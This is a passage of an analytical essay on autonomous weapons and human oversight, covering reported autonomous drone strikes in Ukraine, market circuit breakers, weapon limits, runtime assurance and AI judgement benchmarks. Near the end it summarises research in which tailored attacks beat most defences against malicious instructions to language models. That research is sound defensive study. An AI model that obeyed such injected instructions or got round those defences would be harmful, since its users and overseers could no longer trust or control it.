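A switch shortens only the last two parts of the delay, sending the order and obeying it. The *Gettysburg* had a full crew within reach of its weapons, and its battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A drone far from its base also has nobody beside it, so the weapons whose links are most likely to fail lack the nearby person who makes today's supervised defences tolerable.

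### Two drone attacks in Ukraine

Two attacks in the war in Ukraine may be the first in which people were killed by weapons that no person could stop. The evidence for each comes mainly from one side.

The earlier attack reportedly happened around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and became public on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. According to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the news site Главком, he described the attack to journalists at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

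Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later went to the area and found what he described as a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

No video of the attack exists. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the Ministry of Defence forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he sells drones and says companies are discussing looser rules with the government. The later inspection could confirm that soldiers were dead but not what had killed them, because the front line was full of other weapons.

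Even if everything he said is true, two soldiers and a truck account for only a few of the ten drones. The others may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the inspectors missed. With a video link, operators would have seen each of these outcomes as it happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) similarly argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece calling for a treaty, that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards.

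The drones were also slow. Three to five kilometres in ten minutes is 18 to 30 kilometres an hour. If the drones had sent back a picture, a person would probably have had time to look at each target, so the test does not support the idea that people are too slow for this kind of attack.

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of its article, sets out why Ukrainian officials and experts believe that no person was guiding the drone:

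- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained small Nvidia computers, with stored pictures of the terrain for navigation.
- The code on the computer listed the kinds of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

On this account, people programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its own aiming point there, such as a propane tank. Before reaching the station, it failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

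The physical evidence is better than for the test near Bakhmut. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the experts who read the code were working for one side in the war. The missing antenna is also ambiguous, because a drone that follows a preset route doesn't need one either. The code is stronger evidence, but it shows only what the drone could do, and the drone may have hit the building before it had selected a target.

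Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. That may be right, but the deaths seem to have come from a navigation failure, not from the software mistaking people for propane tanks. A pilot with a live picture might have steered the drone over the building, but it would then have hit the petrol station, possibly killing other people. The case shows that nobody could correct the drone once it had gone off course, but it provides little evidence about how well such drones recognise targets.

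It also shows how long the delay can become when a weapon sends nothing back. Each drone could explode only once, but they came in waves, and the people launching the next wave could not learn from the drones' cameras that an earlier drone had hit a block of flats. They would have had to learn it from the news or another observer.

Fully autonomous attacks may be more common than these two cases suggest. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, though Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

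### The military case for removing the person

Supporters of autonomous weapons give three practical reasons for removing the person. Jamming can cut the link, a mass attack can come faster than people can approve shots, and an enemy may not wait for its own people to approve theirs.

Britain debated all three in 2026. Its policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate" human involvement in decisions about targets, and in February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began a review because it thought the rules were out of date, according to *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* on the Italian site TecnoAndroid. By June, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. One told the Financial Times that Britain's enemies would not bother to keep people in the loop, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use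 of AI in war* (2026). The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that Britain must be able to remove the person from the loop when it has to.

David Omand, who ran the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ in the 1990s, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. He has since changed his mind, partly because drones and hypersonic missiles have made war faster. But he told the Guardian that people should still supervise the machines, according to *Роботи с морал?* on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. He wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" rather than remove them.

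In a saturation attack, one officer facing twenty missiles would struggle to approve each shot, and nobody has proposed a way for people to approve shots at that rate. The officer can still watch the system and switch it off, however, so saturation justifies automatic fire but not the absence of a supervisor. The argument also applies mainly to defence, where the attacker sets the pace.

Even in defence, an attack may have to be larger than it seems before operators run out of time to approve each strike. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones that launch automatically against attacking drones and fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour. Two people are to run it, and one of them must give the final order to strike each target, according to *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The interceptor is already flying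 while the operator decides, so much of the time spent deciding doesn't delay the strike. If all 64 had to strike within five minutes, each operator would have about nine seconds per target, which is very little. An attack half the size would allow nearly twenty.

The argument from jamming covers fewer cases than its supporters imply. Scharre points out that jamming rarely cuts off all communication. Jam-resistant radios can carry small amounts of data over short distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft or vehicle could approve targets from a still picture. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. And a commander who knows where a bridge or a fuel depot is can approve the attack before launch. The argument therefore applies only to targets that move or that nobody has found yet, in places no link can reach. Links apparently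 did reach the area near Bakhmut at least some of the time, since piloted drones flew there afterwards to inspect the results.

Removing the person also fixes one weakness but introduces another. People in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. How well this works is unknown, but it probably wouldn't fool a pilot watching live video. In May a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. One possible explanation, according to TecnoAndroid, is that Russian jamming confused an autonomous system. If so, jamming sent a drone designed to withstand it into the wrong country, and nobody could correct its course.

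The remark about adversaries predicts what an enemy will do but doesn't address how much the enemy would gain. If an enemy's missiles arrive faster because no person approves them, Britain needs faster defences, which is the saturation argument again. If the enemy's drones can hunt soldiers despite jamming and British drones cannot, the enemy has a real advantage, but a British drone with a reliable link would remove much of that advantage. An enemy that saves ten seconds when attacking soldiers on foot gains very little.

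Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, said that human control was still the more effective way to fight at this stage of the war, according to Главком. Full autonomy also requires very complicated planning and creates a serious risk of friendly fire, according to РБК-Україна. If that remains true, an army that keeps its operators gives up less than the British official feared. But this could change quickly as the software improves, and officials who must order weapons years ahead cannot assume that it won't.

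That uncertainty pushes both sides to automate. Small Wars Journal warns that if one country fields swarms that need no approval, others will feel compelled to automate their own defences. Each side may remove its supervisors only because it expects the other to do so. If both did, they would gain no speed advantage and would lose the people who might have stopped an accidental exchange of fire.

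Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, later told Parliament that autonomous weapons could help the armed forces operate in contested areas, but that weapons that select and attack targets must provide for human involvement (UA.News, *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*). He did not say whether a decision made before launch would count, though that is the only kind of involvement possible when nobody can reach the weapon in flight.

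## Automatic limits that stop a weapon without waiting for a person

When nobody can reach a weapon in flight, only the weapon can cut a failure short. Financial markets faced a similar problem before armed forces did, because a faulty trading program can lose a fortune before anyone understands what it is doing. Exchanges and regulators introduced circuit breakers, automatic rules that halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Scharre borrowed the term for weapons, but he wanted people to be the circuit breakers. A weapon could also have an automatic circuit breaker, which needs neither a radio link nor an attentive supervisor.

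### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a large investor sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index to protect its shares against a fall in the market. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A sale of this size would normally have taken several hours, but the program finished it within 20 minutes.

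A program that sells in proportion to trading volume can drive up that volume and so sell even faster. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If high-speed traders buy these and trade them among themselves, total volume may double. The program then sells 9,000, although no new buyers have appeared. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash and warned that high volume in a volatile market is not a reliable sign of willing buyers (reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010*, 2010).

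In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The prices of more than 300 securities varied by over 60 per cent, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

The regulators blamed the selling program and its interaction with high-speed traders' programs. Others disputed this, and in April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. The CFTC's head of enforcement called him "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance" that helped cause the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, as they often do in normal accidents.

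The Chicago exchange's computers helped to end the fall in the futures by automatically pausing trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, but the pause did not cover individual shares, and many of those kept falling. Nobody knew at the time what had gone wrong. The regulators published their findings almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

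Automatic limits weaken one part of the fail-safe argument, the claim that people can stop failures that nobody foresaw. A market circuit breaker can also stop such failures if its designers foresaw the kind of harm they would cause. The designers had to expect that prices might fall too fast, but they did not have to guess why.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

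A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that switched on the new code on the other servers switched on the old program on this one. The old program had once counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the program again, so the program no longer stopped. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

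Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too. They could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault, just as a crew can stop a battery that is shooting at friendly aircraft without knowing why it is doing so. But Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect it. The losses pushed the firm "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC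 fine* (2013).

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. A cut-off at $2 million would have tripped within about a second, and one at $100 million in about 40 seconds.

Another limit did act automatically, blocking orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. It would have missed most of the problem anyway, because it checked the price of trades and the fault was in their number. The SEC suggested a simpler check, comparing the orders that left the software with the orders that had entered it.

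### Market limits and what happened when they all tripped

NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists three layers of automatic limits that American markets now have. One layer is each broker's own controls. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2010, and that Knight broke, brokers must block any order that would take the firm over a preset capital limit, that has an unreasonable price or size, or that looks like a duplicate. The check must happen before the order reaches the market, so it works as a kill switch for the firm.

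The next layer covers individual shares. Exchanges calculate a band around each share's recent average price, and trading in that share pauses if its price gets stuck at the edge of the band. The last layer covers the whole market. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and ends for the day if it falls 20 per cent.

The price bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, after worries about China's economy set off a worldwide sell-off. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), futures on the S&P 500 fell to their 5 per cent limit before the American stock market opened. Once the futures hit that limit, their price could not show how much further they would otherwise have fallen, so traders had less information during the sell-off.

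After the market opened, the price bands halted trading more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts. That is probably the total for all securities, since Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the day's halts.

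Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Traders normally close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, but they cannot do this while trading in either is halted. The halts were probably only part of the reason for the gaps. In its study, the SEC also blamed the way exchanges opened trading that morning, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without halts. Writing for BlackRock, which sells such funds, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) point out in *US Equity Market Structure* that the market worked for most of the day.

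The episode shows how a rule that makes sense for one share can cause trouble when it trips for hundreds at once. Weapons could have a similar problem. Suppose several air-defence batteries protect the same city, and each halts after ten shots in a minute. When a real attack makes one battery halt, its neighbours have to take over its targets, so they fire faster and reach their own limits sooner.

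### Six limits for a weapon

In the damage formula, a cap on shots reduces M, the number of shots available, and a time limit can reduce d, the delay before the weapon stops. A limit on area reduces the number of wrong targets within reach. People set all three limits before the weapon starts operating, and the weapon then enforces them by itself.

| Limit | What the weapon measures | What makes it stop | A fault that gets through |
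|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Its own position | It reaches the edge of the permitted zone | A wrong target inside the zone, or a false position |
| Duration | Time since activation | The time runs out | Any wrong attack before then |
| Target type | How closely an object matches a list of permitted targets | The match is too poor | A friendly aircraft that looks like a listed target |
| Number of shots | Shots fired, in total or per minute | The count reaches the cap | Every wrong shot up to the cap |
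| No-fire zone | The line of fire and the positions of friendly aircraft | The line of fire enters the zone | A friendly aircraft whose position is unknown |
| Self-deactivation | A timer, or nothing if a battery simply runs down | The timer ends or the power fails | Any wrong attack before then, or a broken mechanism |

A time limit doesn't help with a battery that can fire all its missiles in a minute, but it can help a great deal with a weapon that searches for hours. If each Harpy in the earlier example disabled itself after 20 minutes, no more than about four would be in the air at once, instead of about 30.

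A time limit can also restrict how far a weapon travels when its navigation fails. A drone that uses satellite signals both to navigate and to check that it is inside its zone may leave the zone if an enemy jams or falsifies those signals. But if it flies at 30 metres a second and shuts down after 20 minutes, it cannot travel much more than 36 kilometres, even if its navigation fails.

A limit on target type is weak if it relies on the same software that may have misidentified the target. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had classified it as a missile, so a rule that allowed fire only at missiles would have permitted the shot. To add much safety, the limit would have to use a separate measurement, such as the object's speed or a picture from another sensor.

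A cap on shots works without information about the target. For the ten unsupervised batteries with a shared fault, a cap of five shots each would reduce the number of missiles fired at friendly aircraft from 200 to 50, the same total as with a supervisor for each battery. A single cap of five for the whole group would reduce the total to five, but the batteries would have to share their count over a network, which an enemy could jam or hack.

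No-fire zones protect friendly aircraft only if the weapon has their positions. The American C-RAM system already blocks its own fire around friendly aircraft, but the *Gettysburg* had lost its network for sharing positions before it fired on friendly jets. Designers have to decide what happens to the zone when the position data stop. If it disappears, the aircraft lose protection just when the crew is most likely to make a mistake. If it stays or grows, it may stop the ship from defending itself.

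Some landmines deactivate themselves. A 1996 UN protocol says that at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. As a backup, each mine must contain a part that runs down, such as a battery, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If a force scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet this standard, 1,000 are still live after a month and ten after four months. The battery is a good fail-safe because the mine needs power to work, and the battery runs down without a decision by a person or a program. But it doesn't affect what the mine does in its first weeks.

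### Letting a simple program overrule a complicated one

Fixed limits of this kind ignore most of what is happening around the weapon. Engineers have a more responsive method called runtime assurance, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain in detail. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, the system has four parts:

1. A main controller does the work. It can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network.
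2. A monitor checks whether the system is close to breaking a safety rule.
3. A backup controller knows one or a few simple ways to reach safety.
4. A switch gives the backup control when the monitor detects danger.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could now prevent the crash. So the monitor must check whether the backup could still save the car if it took over now. For a car at distance s from the wall, travelling at speed v and able to brake at a rate a, the condition is:

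v² ≤ 2 × a × s

At 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor must brake before the car comes within 25 metres of an obstacle, whatever the main controller commands.

Engineers can test this small monitor and backup thoroughly even if they cannot prove how the main controller will behave. They don't have to repeat that work when they replace the main controller with a more complicated one. This makes the method attractive for machine learning, because a few lines of verified code can keep a drone inside its permitted area even if a neural network steers it in ways nobody can predict.

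The guarantee holds only if the monitor's model of the world is right. On a wet road, the same car might brake at half the rate and need 50 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road would not brake until the car was 25 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it.

Runtime assurance works better for controlling a weapon's movement than its firing. A drone near the edge of its zone can turn back, but many missiles cannot return after launch. The monitor must therefore stop a wrong shot before the weapon fires, which requires reliable information about the target at that moment.

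### A machine as the fail-safe for a pilot

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

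In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

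In this case the machine was the fail-safe for the person. The instructor had noticed the danger early, understood it and had a working radio, but he could only give orders, and the person he was giving them to was unconscious.

Hobbs and colleagues list the developers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions seems to come last because pilots may switch off a system that interferes, and then it can't protect them. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do this. To avoid interfering, the developers measured when pilots would act for themselves. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment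 to recover. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system seldom overrules a pilot who knows what is happening.

The system also does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. With false navigation data, it might turn the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Each exception prevents one kind of accident but leaves the pilot without the system's protection while it applies.

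Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. An earlier AFRL article gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The counts probably differ because they were made at different times.

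Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither reports how many unnecessary pull-ups it made or how many crashes it failed to prevent. A few pilots might also have recovered without it. The evidence is still much better than for most fail-safes, because the system has worked in real emergencies and the Arizona recovery is on video. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that technicians were still maintaining it in March 2026.

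Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a weapon's monitor would, because the ground stays where the map shows it and climbing is almost always safe. Nobody has an equally reliable map of friendly aircraft and civilians. AFRL ran into a mild form of this problem when it developed a version that also prevents mid-air collisions. That version did well in flight tests in 2017, but AFRL could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions. The problem would be harder for a weapon, which would have to avoid people who don't transmit their positions at all.

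### What automatic limits miss and what they cost

An automatic limit covers only what its designers thought to measure. The weapon that nearly hit the church in Serbia was fired as a single shot, in an area where its crew had permission to attack, with no friendly aircraft in the way. Almost every limit in the table would have allowed it. A limit on target type could have saved the building only if the software could tell a church from a radar, or at least detect that it had not found a radar.

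Runtime assurance usually has the same gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing monitors mainly prevent collisions and keep the vehicle in drivable areas, without checking whether a command makes sense for the whole journey. The framework adds checks on whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its budget, but someone still has to write those goals down. A learned monitor might detect dangers that nobody had listed, but engineers would have to establish when to trust it (see *Whether a machine can supply the flexible judgement*).

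Organisations also tend to write rules to prevent a repeat of their last accident. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not look for other ways it might send out wrong orders, and ten months later a different problem caused it to do so again.

Even a limit that measures the right thing can do harm if it trips at the wrong time. A self-driving car can usually stop somewhere safe, but the obvious backup for a weapon is to hold fire, which is safe only if nobody is attacking. Suppose a battery is capped at five shots and twenty real missiles arrive. After the fifth shot, the cap prevents the battery from firing at the missiles that remain. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift can stop for many false alarms because its passengers can nearly always take the stairs. A ship under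 missile attack has no such alternative.

Commanders could raise the cap when they expect a large attack, but a higher cap would allow more wrong shots if the software misread the situation. They could also let the crew lift the cap, or have the weapon prompt the crew to approve more shots as it nears the limit (see *Combining fast machine action with human review*). Either arrangement helps only if the crew has time to judge whether the attack is real.

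An enemy who knows a weapon's automatic limits can exploit them. If a battery stops after five shots, the enemy can send five cheap decoys before the real missiles. If it will not fire near friendly aircraft, an enemy missile can follow one back to base or imitate its signals. Keeping the limits secret and changing them often makes such attacks harder to plan, but may also leave the weapon's own crew unsure when it will stop.

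A market circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, so no trader falls behind by stopping. That would be hard to reproduce in war, where, as Scharre observes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Regulators have also made rules for dealing with mistaken trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. In Defense One, Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on both sides drive a conflict out of control, as trading programs did with the market.

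Suppose two countries' drones meet at a disputed border and a fault makes one of them fire. If one country's drones stop after three shots each and the other's after ten, the first country loses more drones because it was more careful. Each country therefore has a reason to set a higher limit than its rival, or no limit at all. That reason is weakest before fighting begins, when a single mistaken shot could start a war.

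## Whether a machine can supply the flexible judgement

Few automatic limits would have kept the missile over Serbia away from the church, but a program might have done so if it could detect that the picture did not match the order and call off the attack. The fail-safe argument assumes that no such program exists (step 2). That assumption was reasonable in 2016 but is much less so now.

### What brittleness meant in 2016

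Scharre wrote that autonomous systems "lack the ability to step outside their instructions" and use common sense. He gave the example of a soldier who receives bad orders. A soldier told over the radio to attack friendly forces will probably take it for a clumsy enemy trick, and one given the coordinates of his own base as a target will assume that someone made a mistake. A weapon with fixed rules might carry out both orders and might never detect the error. The Patriot system had neither the sensors nor the reasoning to detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

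In a footnote, he allowed one exception for a future machine with general intelligence, which might consider the wider context and adapt. But he thought such a machine could bring more serious problems.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, can probably handle his examples already. If someone gives a current model a map with its own base marked and orders it to bomb that spot, it will very likely object. So step 2 is no longer true of all machines. It is still unclear how well these models cope with strange situations in a war.

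### Games with no instructions

Some of the best evidence on how machines handle the unfamiliar comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that people find easy and machines find hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its newest test, a set of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by trying moves and watching what changes, and then win in as few moves as possible.

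The designers score models on private games so that AI companies can't train on them. On an earlier test, Google's Gemini 3 used the right code numbers for the colours although the prompt did not mention them, so it had probably seen similar puzzles in training.

People can solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare all models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

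With the second kind of software, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even machines that won would need many more moves than people. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring above 97 per cent, but not the software each had used.

These scores refute the strong version of brittleness, in which a machine fails badly whenever it meets something its makers did not plan for.

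### What the games leave out

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had less than ten seconds to act. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has more time, because the grid changes only when the player makes a move, not while the player thinks. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the organisers allowed eight hours for three games in trials of an early version.

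ARC Prize also ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which gives a rough idea of what a time limit might do. With the standard software, Astra's score fell from 62.7 per cent at the highest setting to 17.5 per cent at the low one. With the software that preserved its reasoning, it still scored 98 per cent at the low setting. Less reasoning can therefore greatly reduce a model's performance or hardly affect it, depending on the software around it.

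A player can also learn a game by trying things, and some games allow a move to be undone. A weapon system cannot test whether an aircraft is friendly by firing at it, because the shot cannot be undone.

The biggest difference may be that the grid is always accurate. The games are deterministic, and no opponent falsifies what the player sees. The officers who dealt with false nuclear warnings, by contrast, had to work out that their displays were wrong. A model can be very good at inferring rules from reliable evidence and still be poor at noticing that its evidence is false. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

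### What a small weapon can carry

The leading models run on racks of processors in data centres. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried small Nvidia computers from the Jetson Orin family. One board in that family, the Orin NX, has up to 16 gigabytes of memory and can read about 100 gigabytes a second from it.

The reading speed matters because the board has to read nearly all of a typical language model's stored numbers to produce each token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. A model with 8 billion numbers, each stored in half a byte, takes up 4 gigabytes. The board can read it at most 25 times a second, so it can produce at most 250 tokens in ten seconds. That is under 200 words of reasoning, and producing them at that rate leaves no reading capacity for the camera or the navigation.

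Smaller models also seem to lose most of their ability on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5 per cent on its 2019 puzzle test, close to the best score of 98.5, but at only 2.55 per cent on the new games. Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 89 per cent on the old test and 2.82 per cent on the new one. A buyer who tested a drone's software only on the older kind of problem could badly overestimate the software's ability.

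Large models improved quickly, so small ones may well catch up. Warships and air-defence batteries also have room for much larger computers. For now, though, the drones that most often lose contact with people are the weapons least able to carry a good substitute for human judgement.

### Getting a program to hold back

A machine can hold fire in a strange situation without understanding it, as long as it can detect that the situation is strange. Engineers call this anomaly detection. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar pictures give similar lists. In one common method, engineers store the lists from the training pictures and measure how far each new picture's list is from them. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the weapon does not fire.

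*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many of these detectors. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, one of the better detectors identified the unfamiliar one about 96 per cent of the time when it was very different from the training data, and about 78 per cent of the time when it was fairly similar. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Detectors also did worse when they had to accept poor pictures of familiar objects, such as blurred ones. A detector strict enough to notice a new type of vehicle may therefore stop a weapon from firing at a known type in the rain.

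The danger is an unfamiliar object that the network classifies as ordinary. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made pictures that look to people like static or abstract patterns but that a network labelled as everyday objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Anomaly detection might not have saved the Tornado either, because the Patriot's computer had matched the jet to a description of an anti-radiation missile, so the track may not have looked unusual.

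Another method is abstention, in which the program gives no answer when its confidence score is low. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 objects into hostile and friendly and would get 50 wrong. Engineers set a confidence threshold that removes 40 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. That leaves 10 errors in 860 answers, so the error rate drops from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The program gives no warning of the remaining 10 errors, because their confidence scores are above the threshold.

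Language models can abstain by saying that they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no good answer, such as ones that rested on a false premise or left out a necessary fact. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average. This is worrying for weapons because orders can also rest on false premises, as when a weapon is ordered to destroy a radar that isn't there.

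A program can also defer, which means passing the case to a person. It should do so when:

p(machine) × C > p(person) × C + W

Here p is the chance that the machine or the person decides wrongly, C is the harm from a wrong decision and W is the harm from waiting. Suppose a wrong shot kills two people, and the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the person 4 per cent. Deferring to the person saves 0.12 lives per decision on average, so it is worthwhile only if waiting does less harm than that.

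Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested deferral on mammograms in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. Their system learned from past cases which of an AI's confidence scores were reliable, and sent cases with other scores to doctors. On British screening records it cut false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers. However, if a new kind of case made the AI wrong at a score that used to be reliable, the system would not pass it on. Deferral also requires time for a person to review the case, which the doctors had, and a drone without a communications link cannot defer to anyone.

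An enemy will search for whatever gets past these checks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences meant to stop language models from obeying malicious instructions. Most of the defences' designers had reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks tailored to each defence beat most of them over 90 per cent of the time. The researchers could try repeatedly, which is harder for an enemy who must build a decoy and wait for a weapon to fly over it. But an enemy who captures a working drone can experiment on it for as long as they like.

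Weapons could also adapt by learning in the field. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues that this would undermine certification, because the weapon would no longer behave as it did in the tests. The enemy could also use camouflage and electronic warfare to distort what the weapon learns.

### A second program as a check

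Since one program can be confidently wrong, a weapon could carry two and fire only when both agree. Suppose each mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy once in 100 encounters. If their errors are independent, both make the mistake once in 10,000. If the second program shares half of the first one's errors, both are wrong once in 200, so adding it only halves the risk.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such errors are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities separately write a program to the same specification. The program was for missile defence and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They then ran every program on a million test cases.

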